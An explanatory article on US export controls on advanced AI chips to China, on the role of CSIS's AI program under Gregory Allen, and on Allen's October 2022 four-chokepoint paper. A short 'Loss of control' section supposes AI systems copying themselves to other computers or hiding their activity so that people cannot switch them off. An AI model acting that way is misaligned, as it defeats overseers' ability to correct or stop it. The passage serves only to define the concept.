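# CSIS's AI Center and US Chip Export Controls on China

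## The chip controls and the CSIS program that wrote about them

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. It has revised the restrictions every year since. The Biden administration mostly tightened them, while the second Trump administration has tightened some and loosened others. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the government's reasons: to keep the American lead in chips and AI, to slow China's progress, including in defense, and to hinder military-civil fusion, China's policy of making commercial technology available to its armed forces.

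The rules are long and technical, and many officials and journalists learned what they meant from a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Much of its writing on the subject came from a small AI program under Gregory C. Allen, a former Pentagon official. The controls work by cutting off particular steps in making an AI chip, so a reader needs some idea of that process to follow his and his colleagues' arguments.

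### From design file to data center

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design AI chips with tens of billions of transistors, too many to arrange by hand. Their engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to place the transistors, route the wiring between them and check the design for errors before manufacturing. Most of this software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business that grew out of an American one.

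Nvidia designs its AI processors but relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, to make them. For the best processors, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine removes the material the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection tools check for faults along the way. This cycle repeats for months.

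Lithography largely determines how small the features can be, and so which node a factory can reach. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometers (nm); smaller numbers are more advanced. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of a much shorter wavelength. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV machine, but this technique, called multi-patterning, is slower and spoils more chips. The leading suppliers of the other machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

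A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so chip companies place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory in vertical stacks, right beside the processor and join the two in a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all HBM. The finished parts go into servers in data centers, where developers link thousands of chips to train a single AI model, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of each chip. Developers can rent this equipment by the hour from cloud companies instead of buying it.

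Cost and know-how are the main reasons so few firms hold these positions. ASML and its suppliers spent decades on EUV before it earned money, and only a handful of chipmakers can afford the machines, which leaves little room for a second seller. A newcomer would also lack what the established firms learned from years of adjusting their tools inside their customers' factories. The firms also depend on one another. ASML, for example, is Dutch but makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego.

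Allen built his best-known paper, from October 2022, around four chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that one country or a few firms dominate, so that withholding it blocks everything downstream. The dependence is mutual because China is a very large customer. According to the Congressional Research Service, American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024. These figures exclude any sales American firms made to China through third countries.

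### How the controls work

Export controls are rules that require a government license to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for chips. Much of their effect therefore depends on which licenses BIS grants.

BIS uses two main lists to decide when an exporter needs a license. The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical properties, and BIS can require a license for a listed item depending on the destination country or intended use. The Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a license, which BIS usually refuses. The first Trump administration relied mostly on the Entity List, adding firms such as Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. The Biden administration added more organizations but relied mainly on controls that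 cover all of China.

Companies on the Entity List can still receive exports under license. Between November 2020 and April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading foundry, although both were on the list. Its guidance for SMIC restricted technology for nodes below 10 nm but left older nodes, from 14 nm up, largely unrestricted. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses license applications unless there is an exceptional reason to grant them, but it explained in October 2023 that it could still consider and approve individual cases. The more lenient validated end-user program lets suppliers ship to customers that BIS has approved in advance, without a separate license each time.

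Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so US export controls would have little effect if they covered only goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. For example, BIS claims authority over a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, even if it never enters the United States, because TSMC makes it with American machines. In 2020, BIS applied the rule to Huawei, bringing under US control any firm in the world that used American tools to make chips for the company. In December 2024, it applied the rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted countries whose own policies were in line with Washington's. Allied governments could therefore keep American officials out of their companies' sales by adopting similar controls.

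BIS also needs a way to decide which chips are too powerful. Since 2023 it has used total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so the same chip, at 600 square millimeters, has a density of 8. BIS uses density as well because a buyer could otherwise get around a limit on total performance by combining many small chips that are each under the limit but as advanced as the chip the rule was meant to stop.

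Violating the export controls can lead to large penalties, though enforcement is slow. Cadence, a design-software company, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million in penalties for sales to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015.

### The main rules, 2022 to 2026

The entries up to mid-September 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service, except that they date the first restriction on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall within the earlier limits, to April 2025. The Service's table gives May, but it also cites an Nvidia securities filing that it dates to April 9. David Feith, an advocate of strict controls who testified to the Senate in June 2026, also gives April.

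- October 2022: BIS requires licenses to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and widens the foreign direct product rule.
- January 2023: BIS extends the October 2022 controls to Macau.
- October 2023: BIS changes its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits, and tightens its equipment controls.
- October 2024: BIS opens the validated end-user program to data centers around the world.
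- December 2024: BIS controls high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and adds 140 organizations to the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would sort all countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, with China in the lowest.
- March 2025: BIS adds 42 Chinese organizations to the Entity List.
- April 2025: the Trump administration requires a license for the H20.
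- May 2025: BIS rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, warns that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips violates US controls, and requires licenses for sales of design software to China.
- July 2025: BIS drops the design-software requirement after China agrees to resume licensing rare earth magnets, and the administration reverses course on the H20.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and of a comparable AMD chip, on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds.
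- September 2025: BIS adds 23 Chinese organizations to the Entity List and withdraws validated end-user status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China, effective at the end of the year.
- Late September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed organizations own by half or more.
- November 2025: BIS suspends that ownership rule for one year, until November 9, 2026.
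- December 8, 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.
- January 13, 2026: the administration publishes the conditions for such sales.

Politico's *US to allow powerful AI chip sales to China, Trump says* (2025) gives the December date. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that the conditions included testing in an American laboratory and a cap on exports at half the quantity sold in the United States. One day after the rules appeared, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization. Permission from Washington did not guarantee delivery, because the Chinese government had its own reasons for keeping American chips out.

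### CSIS and its AI program

CSIS describes itself as a bipartisan nonprofit policy research organization. It takes no institutional position on any of these rules, though its experts do. Allen (2025) opened his Senate subcommittee testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, with the customary notice that CSIS "does not take policy positions" and that the views were his own. When newspapers report that CSIS favors a control, they usually mean that one of its scholars does.

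Allen came to CSIS from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he had been director of strategy and policy. CSIS (2022) announced on April 14, 2022, that he would direct a new AI Governance Project inside its Strategic Technologies Program, which James Andrew Lewis ran. He was in that post when the first big rule appeared in October, and he wrote his paper on it, *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, for the project. CSIS (2023) did not launch the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies until April 3, 2023, with Allen as founding director and money from one of its trustees, the software entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani. Later accounts tend to treat the project and the center as one. SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker's biography for a chip-industry fair, lists the 2022 paper among his work as founding director of the center, although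 he published it about six months before the center opened.

His directorship ended in the spring of 2025, though the exact date is unclear. CSIS still called him director in the description of a podcast episode with Andrew Freedman, which appears in CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* between episodes on news of April 2025. By June 9, when he took part in a public conversation with the head of a defense company, he was senior adviser, according to CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025). CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta the new director on November 4. Mehta had led work on responsible AI policy at Google, overseen domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and worked on technology policy at the White House. He had written his doctorate on AI competition between the United States and China.

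Allen stayed on as senior adviser and host of the center's podcast, *The AI Policy Podcast*, until the following spring. He announced that he was leaving CSIS in the April 16, 2026 episode, and Mehta took over as host. Allen now runs his own research firm, Decision Tree Research. Mehta was still director and host in September 2026. Allen therefore led the program when it published its papers from 2022 to early 2025, advised it for the next year, and had left before it published anything after April 2026.

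CSIS's work on chip controls was also never confined to one program. The *Wadhwani AI Center* web page lists two semiconductor papers dated May 30, 2023. One is by Allen and Akhil Thadani. The other is by Emily Benson, Japhet Quitzon and William Alan Reinsch, who held a CSIS chair in international business, a trade post separate from the AI program. Three months earlier, Benson had also written a paper with Allen on the deal that brought Japan and the Netherlands into the controls. CSIS was publishing on Huawei and American restrictions as early as December 2020, before it had an AI program under Allen. The CSIS name on a chip paper is therefore weak evidence of which program produced it, and identifying the program requires checking the byline and date.

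### Loss of control

Many people who work on AI worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. This danger has no necessary connection with China. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice acts against its maker's intentions, but this is not loss of control, because the maker can withdraw it. It would be loss of control if people could not withdraw a system, for instance because it had copied itself to other computers, or had hidden what it was doing until people depended on it too much to switch it off.

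Misuse differs from loss of control because the system does what its user asks and the harm comes from the request, as when a criminal has a model write malicious software. In military competition, too, the concern is that a rival's systems will work as intended, as when an American general worries about Chinese drone swarms. Loss of control would threaten a system's owners along with everyone else, and it could start as easily in a Californian laboratory as in a Chinese one.

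Chip controls are aimed at military competition, and they may hinder some misuse by the Chinese state. Their effect on the risk of loss of control is indirect and debatable. Fewer chips in China could mean fewer developers close to building the most dangerous systems, and perhaps less pressure on American companies to hurry. However, the controls don't limit what those companies build at home, and a government that believes it is in a race may be less willing to slow them down. The dangers can also overlap, since an army that rushes an untested system into service is more likely to lose control of it. An author who warns about powerful AI in Chinese hands may not be thinking about loss of control.

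## Who shaped the October 2022 rule

Allen's project at CSIS was less than six months old when BIS issued its first big chip rule on October 7, 2022. The White House had already been working on the policy for more than a year. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of the administration's China policy. They trace the thinking behind the rule to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that reported to Congress, and do not name CSIS as a source.

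Their history relies on officials' memories of their own achievements, a weakness they acknowledge, and several of the people they thank had pushed for the controls. But they report Treasury officials' case against strict limits, and anyone can check the careers and dates they give.

### What the Trump administration had already done

The first Trump administration used two chokepoints against China. One was ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, recalled in a 2026 interview with The Wire China that Matt Pottinger and his colleagues in the Trump White House worked to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. The machines are Dutch exports, so Washington needed the Dutch government to block the sales, and it did. ASML had never sold an EUV machine to China when Allen spoke to The Wire China in late 2023.

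The other chokepoint was the American equipment inside foreign chip factories. BIS had relied on it when applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, and did so again in 2022 on a much larger scale. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) pointed out that every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, so the new rule gave BIS authority over every advanced AI chip in the world. At the time, Martijn Rasser directed the technology program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Kevin Wolf is a lawyer who used to work at BIS. They also noted that the Trump administration had continued to license some older technology for Huawei, whereas the Biden administration announced a presumption of denial for AI chips going anywhere in China.

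Nazak Nikakhtar, a Commerce Department official in Trump's first term, told GZERO Media that AI had been on BIS's agenda since Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Estevez sees the Biden administration's actions as a continuation of the Trump administration's. Biden's officials did not need a think tank to persuade them that withholding a machine could hold back a Chinese company, because Trump's officials had already tried it. They still had to decide whether to do the same to China's entire AI industry.

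### From CSET to the White House

Since the Trump years, CSET had been preparing proposals to cut the flow of American and allied chips and chipmaking equipment to China's military. The commission, which published its final report in 2021, studied the same supply chain. Chivvis and Hsia credit researchers at the two bodies with finding that China would have great difficulty replacing banned chips with its own, because it lacked the expertise to build the necessary equipment, which relied on American technology. Withholding both chips and equipment could therefore set China back much further than withholding chips alone.

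People from both bodies then took jobs in the government. Jason Matheny, CSET's director, became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, working in both the White House science office and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Chris McGuire, a State Department official who had been the commission's director of research, joined the NSC's technology team. McGuire and Chhabra, with the NSC's international economics staff, led the search for effective chokepoints and legal ways to use them.

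BIS had to issue the regulation. Its head, Estevez, had spent much of his career buying equipment for the Pentagon. Estevez, Chivvis and Hsia do not name the BIS staff who wrote the text, so we can identify only the people who designed the policy.

The NSC team believed that AI systems improve with the computing power used to train them, and that the gains compound. On this view, a small early restriction would lead to a large gap later, so acting quickly was important. The team formed its view of the risks partly through informal contacts with the leading AI companies, so those companies may also have been a source of the idea. Speakers on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* pointed out that the rule came a month before ChatGPT, when people outside the companies did not yet generally accept that more data and computing power would keep producing stronger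 systems.

### A plan that waited a year

In the summer of 2021 the NSC's Principals Committee, where cabinet-level officials meet, approved an internal technology strategy that set out the approach. A first plan for the controls was ready by late 2021, but it stalled for months because the agencies disagreed about how strict the controls should be.

The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy Departments wanted tight controls. The Treasury argued most openly against them, with some support from the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did, and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, which they thought would give the United States leverage in later negotiations over AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Estevez's boss, leaned toward the Treasury's view. Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied hard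 against the controls. Biden eventually sided with the NSC, but the argument delayed the rule and made officials more cautious in applying it. Officials decided to update the limits every year as chips improved.

In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China reacted furiously. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that this "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the controls.

BIS had already begun to act by letter, which lets it tell an individual company that certain exports now need a license without first publishing a rule. Earlier in 2022 it had sent such letters to three American chip equipment makers, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials. On August 26 the administration privately told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips, then its best for AI, now needed licenses for China and Russia. The restrictions on Nvidia and AMD became public on September 1. Allen wrote in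 *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that they brought the administration weeks of criticism because people could see only part of the policy.

Freifeld and Alper (2022), in *Biden to hit China with broader curbs*, reported for Reuters on September 12 that the administration would broaden the restrictions the following month. In the Fox Business version, they added that the new regulations would build on the letters to the three equipment makers. After that, anyone following the subject knew roughly what was coming, so even a think-tank paper that called for such a rule in late September would be poor evidence that the think tank influenced it.

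Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the policy its best-known phrase in a speech on September 16, when he said the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible" over its rivals in technologies such as AI. The government had previously tried to stay about two generations ahead of China. Chivvis and Hsia write that officials gave this up because developers would soon be able to match the newest chips by combining many older ones, especially if they could ignore the cost and electricity use. A two-generation gap would then no longer keep China from training advanced AI.

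Sullivan and his colleagues also described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies. The Principals Committee had approved the strategy more than a year before his speech, so he was announcing a decision officials had already made in outline.

On September 30, a week before the rule, Chhabra explained how the NSC chose its targets, in a conversation recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said it made no sense to restrict something that China could copy overnight or that a company in another country would sell instead. Chipmaking equipment passed the first test because China could replace the machines only slowly and at great cost. It did not yet fully pass the second, because Dutch and Japanese firms made some of the equipment and their governments had not agreed to matching controls. BIS issued the rule anyway. Later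 that month, Estevez said BIS had felt obliged to act when it did for national security reasons, according to a summary of his remarks on the legal site JD Supra.

### The reasons BIS gave

In a statement that Rasser and Wolf quote, BIS justified the rule by saying that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. It said China could also use them to make its military planning and autonomous systems faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses.

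The rule had five main parts, in their account:

- a ban on supplying China with leading AI chips, or electronics containing them, without a license;
- controls on equipment for making advanced logic chips, the kind that process data;
- a ban on Americans servicing or otherwise supporting Chinese factories that make advanced chips;
- controls on American parts and technology that China could use to build chipmaking equipment of its own;
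- controls on foreign-made items destined for Chinese supercomputers, or for 28 organizations that had supported the Chinese military's high-performance computing.

To ban American support, BIS used the government's existing power to stop Americans from assisting weapons of mass destruction programs abroad. It treated work on advanced chips in China as such assistance, reasoning that under military-civil fusion the chips would serve the weapons programs. Washington had for decades banned exports to China of items designed for military use, so the rule was new in its treatment of ordinary commercial products.

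Estevez gave much the same reasons in 2026. He compared access to the best chips to having better radar than an opponent, and said the purpose was to slow China's development of AI for military use.

Chivvis and Hsia found that Biden's officials also saw the controls as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and to the power it might bring over economies, societies and armies. Emily Kilcrease, a former trade official at CNAS, told the New York Times Magazine, "We said there are key tech areas that China should not advance in" (Palmer 2023, *'An Act of War'*). The officials may well have been sincere about their military reasons, but those reasons explain only part of what they hoped to achieve.

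Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, argues that nobody carried out a cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 controls (Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, 2026). Estevez says that BIS used a checklist for every major control, covering whether it would work, whether BIS could enforce it, how it would affect American industry, whether allies were needed and how China might retaliate. Both could be right, since officials can consider a cost without estimating its size.

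### Whether CSIS had a part

When CSIS announced Allen's project in April 2022, the Principals Committee had already approved the strategy and a first plan for the controls existed, so the project cannot have supplied the original idea. It could still have influenced details over the next six months, but Estevez, Chivvis and Hsia do not mention any CSIS paper, briefing or staff member that did.

In his 2023 interview, Allen did not claim to have helped draft the rule either. He described his October 2022 paper as an analysis of the rule. When the interviewer asked why the government now seemed to want to hold China back immediately instead of limiting its future progress, Allen offered two possible explanations and speculated about what "people in the [Biden] administration" might be thinking. One would expect an outside analyst to answer this way, though an insider might too.

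Outsiders had little opportunity to influence the text. Officials worked in relative secrecy so that China would not learn how much they were planning. The Commerce Department then issued the text as an interim final rule, according to the legal note *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability*. An agency can put such a rule into force first and invite public comments afterwards.

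Some uncertainty remains, because other CSIS experts had been writing about restrictions on Huawei since at least December 2020, and a private conversation with an official would leave no public record. Allen had also worked at the Pentagon, which favored strict controls, and may have dealt with the subject there before he joined CSIS. Chivvis and Hsia do not mention him in their account of the controls, and any contribution he made at the Pentagon would have been as a government official. The available evidence points to CSET and the commission, and does not suggest that CSIS also shaped the rule.

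### Three kinds of influence

A think tank can influence export controls by supplying the idea for a rule, explaining the rule once it exists, or pressing the government to change it. A claim that it did one of these is not evidence that it did another, and the three are easy to confuse when the same person writes about the rules for years.

To show that a think tank supplied an idea, one needs a proposal that predates the government's decision and some connection between the two, such as an official saying he used the paper or its author taking a job in the office that prepared the rule. Similar wording alone is weak evidence, because everyone who studied the chip supply chain was looking at the same few companies. CSET meets both conditions for October 2022, though it shares the credit with the commission and with the Trump officials who had already used chokepoints against Huawei and in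 the EUV case.

A person can explain a rule without any contact with the people who wrote it. Evidence that an explanation was influential has to come from the officials, reporters, companies or foreign governments who took their understanding of the rule from a particular author. The evidence is more convincing if they had other explanations to choose from and repeated something distinctive in that author's.

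Other explanations of the rule were available in October 2022. Wolf went through it on a podcast the weekend after it appeared, and Schneider and Zhang published the conversation on October 11 as *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (2022). Estevez discussed the rule in public at CNAS on October 27 (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). CSIS also published another paper on it, *A Seismic Shift*. Allen still stood out. The Wire China introduced him in 2023 as one of the most influential analysts of the controls in Washington, which is good evidence of his reputation but does not identify anyone whose view he changed.

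Influence is hardest to show when CSIS pressed for a change, because officials had planned from the start to revise the controls every year. If a CSIS author calls for a tighter limit in the spring and BIS tightens it in the autumn, BIS may only have been keeping to its schedule. A stronger case would need a specific recommendation that CSIS made before BIS or anyone else proposed it, and that BIS then adopted in recognizable form. An official's acknowledgment would also help. The assessment should include recommendations that BIS ignored, since an author who makes enough recommendations will sometimes match BIS's decisions by chance.

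The government may also have been working on the same change already. Allen said in 2023 that the attempt to cut off spare parts for Chinese chip factories would work only if many more countries joined in. But according to Rasser and Wolf, White House officials had been discussing equipment controls with the Netherlands and Japan since Biden's inauguration, so later progress with allies would not by itself show that Allen had persuaded anyone.

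CSIS authors do not all argue for the same policy. Triolo cites a November 2024 CSIS study that found the controls were costing American companies market share and speeding up China's relative progress. Any influence on a later rule has to be credited to the author who argued for that change.

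## The October 2022 paper and its four chokepoints

Critics had argued that the restrictions on Nvidia and AMD would help China, and those restrictions had been public for five weeks when BIS issued the full rule. Allen responded within days of the rule in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which CSIS published with money from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization that former Google chief Eric Schmidt co-founded. He argued that the critics had seen one part of a four-part policy, and that the other parts addressed their objection.

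### The case against banning Nvidia's chips

The critics argued that banning Nvidia's best chips would help China in the long run. China's own AI chip designers could not win customers at home because Nvidia's and AMD's chips were faster. Without customers, they could not spread their costs over large sales or persuade programmers to write software for their products, so they could not catch up. If Washington imposed a ban, Chinese buyers would have to turn to these companies. China's data centers would suffer for a few years, but its chip designers would get the sales they needed.

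Allen thought this reasoning was sound, and his account of Nvidia's strength gave investors more cause to worry. Customers stay with Nvidia partly because leaving CUDA, its software for programming its chips, means solving hard software problems that Nvidia has already solved for them. Allen cited a Fubon Securities estimate that Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. A ban on those sales would give Chinese companies a strong motive to build a shared alternative to CUDA, which could later take business from Nvidia in other countries. Investors who knew only about the September restrictions had good reason to sell Nvidia's shares.

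Allen replied that a Chinese company could take Nvidia's customers only if it could design a competing chip and find someone to make it. It would need design software and a foundry. If foreign foundries refused its orders, it would need a Chinese foundry with good machines, and if foreign companies stopped selling those machines, it would need Chinese machines to replace them. He argued that the October rule blocked all of these routes.

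### AI chips

The ban on selling the best AI chips covered all of China. Allen wrote that under military-civil fusion, Washington could not keep chips from the army while selling them to companies. He gave the example of the National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the Chinese military. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling it high-end Xeon processors, but the university used shell companies to get them and built new supercomputers with them. The Cadence case later supported his argument, since the same university had obtained Cadence's design software while the university was on the Entity List.

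The ban applied only to chips that met two thresholds, which Allen gave as a computing speed of 300 trillion operations per second and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the legal text, sets the speed threshold as a score of 4,800, which matches Allen's figure only for 16-bit operations. Officials exempted chips that work alone, such as those in game consoles, by requiring a fast connection as well.

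BIS also required licenses for much weaker chips, some performing as few as 8 trillion operations per second, if the seller knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. Without this control, which Allen did not discuss, a military laboratory could have bought large numbers of chips that were each under the limit and combined them.

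Allen called the license requirement a ban in practice, because officials had said they would presume denial even for an American company's data center in China. BIS still expected the new chip controls to bring in about 1,600 extra license applications a year, compared with a few dozen for chipmaking equipment. This estimate does not contradict Allen, since companies may apply without much hope of success, but it suggests that BIS expected exporters to test the policy.

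### Design software

With Nvidia's best chips barred from China, a Chinese competitor would need software to design its own. Allen wrote that BIS already presumed it would deny licenses to export American design software to about 28 listed Chinese chip-design and supercomputing organizations. They could still use pirated copies, or copies they had bought before the restrictions. BIS responded by restricting what they could do with the finished design.

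Under the new rule, a company based in China that designed a high-end AI chip with American software needed a license to send the production files to a foundry abroad. The foreign direct product rule also gave BIS authority over the finished chip. BIS explained that Chinese-designed chips had previously ended up with the Chinese military. Allen added that any foundry accepting such an order would risk losing its supply of American machines. He compared the policy with the earlier restrictions on Huawei, which had forced its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, out of the market for several years.

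Allen said in summary that the United States had blocked China from using the best design software for high-end chips, but the rule does not go that far. It covers software "specially designed" to develop or produce controlled items, but chip companies use the same general design programs for many kinds of chip. BIS did not require licenses for ordinary sales of design software to China until May 2025, and then only briefly. In 2022 a Chinese designer could often still get the software but could not have an advanced AI chip made abroad.

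Allen also wrote that Chinese organizations on the Entity List could no longer have chips of any kind made abroad. BIS imposed this broader restriction on only 28 named organizations, though Huawei was already under a similar one. Allen said the aim was to put these "roughly 28" chip-design and supercomputing firms out of business. But they included four universities, seven national supercomputing centers and AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek, and it makes little sense to speak of putting a university out of business. BIS even promised to consider case by case any items that SenseTime and another company, Yitu, needed to detect or treat infectious diseases.

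Despite the controls on chips and designs, a company could still design its chip in China with pirated older software and have a Chinese factory make it on an older production process. Allen noted that Huawei had announced a similar plan for 2022, with a revived HiSilicon.

### Chipmaking equipment

To close that route, BIS restricted what Chinese factories could buy. Allen pointed out that a factory depends on its American suppliers long after it buys a machine, because it needs their engineers on site to give advice, solve problems and make repairs. Washington could therefore put pressure on factories that already had the machines.

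BIS set a different limit for each of three kinds of chip:

| Type of chip | Allen's paper | BIS's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | FinFET, in practice about 16 nm and below, and the more advanced gate-all-around type | Any non-planar transistor, or a 16/14 nm node or below |
| DRAM (working memory) | 18 nm and below | 18 nm half-pitch or less |
| NAND (storage memory) | 128 layers or more | 128 layers or more |

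In a FinFET, or fin field-effect transistor, the part that carries the current stands up from the silicon like a fin. The gate, which turns the current on and off, surrounds the fin on three sides, so less power is wasted. Engineers call this kind of transistor non-planar because it is not flat. Half-pitch is half the distance between one line and the next in a repeating pattern. NAND makers stack memory cells in layers, so NAND chips with more layers are more advanced.

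Allen reported the limits correctly but was less exact about how BIS applied them. He wrote that all equipment for making FinFET logic chips would now need a license for China, but only eleven kinds of deposition machine needed one wherever in China they were going. For most other machines, the requirement depended on the factory. If a factory made chips beyond any of the limits, an American supplier needed a license to send it anything, including old machines and spare parts. But the supplier could sell an etching machine without a license to a Chinese factory that made only older chips and was not on the Entity List. If the supplier did not know what the factory made, it needed a license for most chipmaking items.

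BIS was also more lenient toward foreign-owned factories in China. It would presume denial of license applications for Chinese-owned factories but decide case by case for those whose owners had headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries, even if both made the same memory chip.

BIS put the equipment controls into force on October 7, two weeks before the controls on AI chips, which left little time for last-minute orders. But Chinese companies had been expecting such controls. Allen reported that they had been buying far more equipment than they needed for production and that the effect of this hoarding was not yet clear.

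Three weeks before the rule, Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher of Carnegie China argued in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) that banning sales of older machines would hurt American companies and might do little to stop Chinese firms from innovating. They noted that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, had reported in July that SMIC was producing 7 nm chips with tools meant for 14 nm and above. They wanted Washington to concentrate on advancing its own technology.

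Allen did not mention SMIC's 7 nm chip. He wrote that SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nm only that year, eight years after Intel, which made the company look further behind than TechInsights had found. The 7 nm chip was a simple one for mining bitcoin, and CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* still described SMIC's claim as unverified. But if the claim was true, SMIC could go beyond the limit with machines it already owned, and a ban on new machines would hold it back less than Allen supposed.

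### Parts for the equipment

If Chinese factories could not buy foreign machines, Chinese companies could try to build their own. Allen considered making these machines the hardest American advantage to copy, because China would have to repeat about seventy years of work by the American industry. BIS made catching up harder by restricting the American parts that Chinese toolmakers would need.

On this point the rule was stricter than Allen described. He wrote that it covered items on the Commerce Control List, but BIS required a license for any item under its authority, listed or not, if the supplier knew it would go into developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China. The rule applied even to parts for older kinds of equipment, such as Chinese lithography machines able to print features smaller than 2.5 micrometers, which the industry had achieved decades earlier. A Chinese toolmaker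 therefore needed a license to buy American parts for a machine that makes older chips, even though Chinese factories could still buy many similar machines from American companies.

Allen exaggerated when he said China would be "starting from scratch" without those parts. According to *A Seismic Shift*, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron were reportedly testing etching machines from China's AMEC, and another Chinese company, SMEE, was working on a lithography machine that could be used for 5 nm chips. China was weaker in some kinds of equipment than others, and it could still buy from Dutch and Japanese suppliers whose governments had not yet joined the controls.

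### What Allen thought the rule revealed

Allen thought Biden's officials expected China to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, hack companies and set up networks of shell companies to escape its dependence on American chips. They chose four controls that supported one another because, in his view, the previous decade had shown that anything less would fail.

The Cold War offers some reason to doubt that even strict controls would succeed. The United States and its allies limited technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that the current controls on China are similarly porous. It also argues that control regimes tend to grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect.

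Allen also concluded that Washington was using its power sparingly. Its technology controls on Russia that year were meant to damage the whole economy, while the controls on China had a limited set of targets. Critics said the United States was wasting its leverage by using it so early, because China would respond by becoming less dependent. Allen called this an investment, since the controls would protect the American lead that gave Washington its leverage. He linked them to the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry.

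William Reinsch of CSIS, a former Commerce Department official, was less sure that the investment would pay off. In CSIS's *Export Control*, he wrote that the old policy of staying a generation or two ahead had worked because companies spent their earnings from China on the next generation of products. It had also given China less reason to develop its own technology. But he thought this policy might have "run out of gas" because Xi Jinping had already chosen technological independence. The disagreement depends largely on how much American controls add to an effort China had already begun. If they add little, the main cost is lost sales, which would also reduce the money for research.

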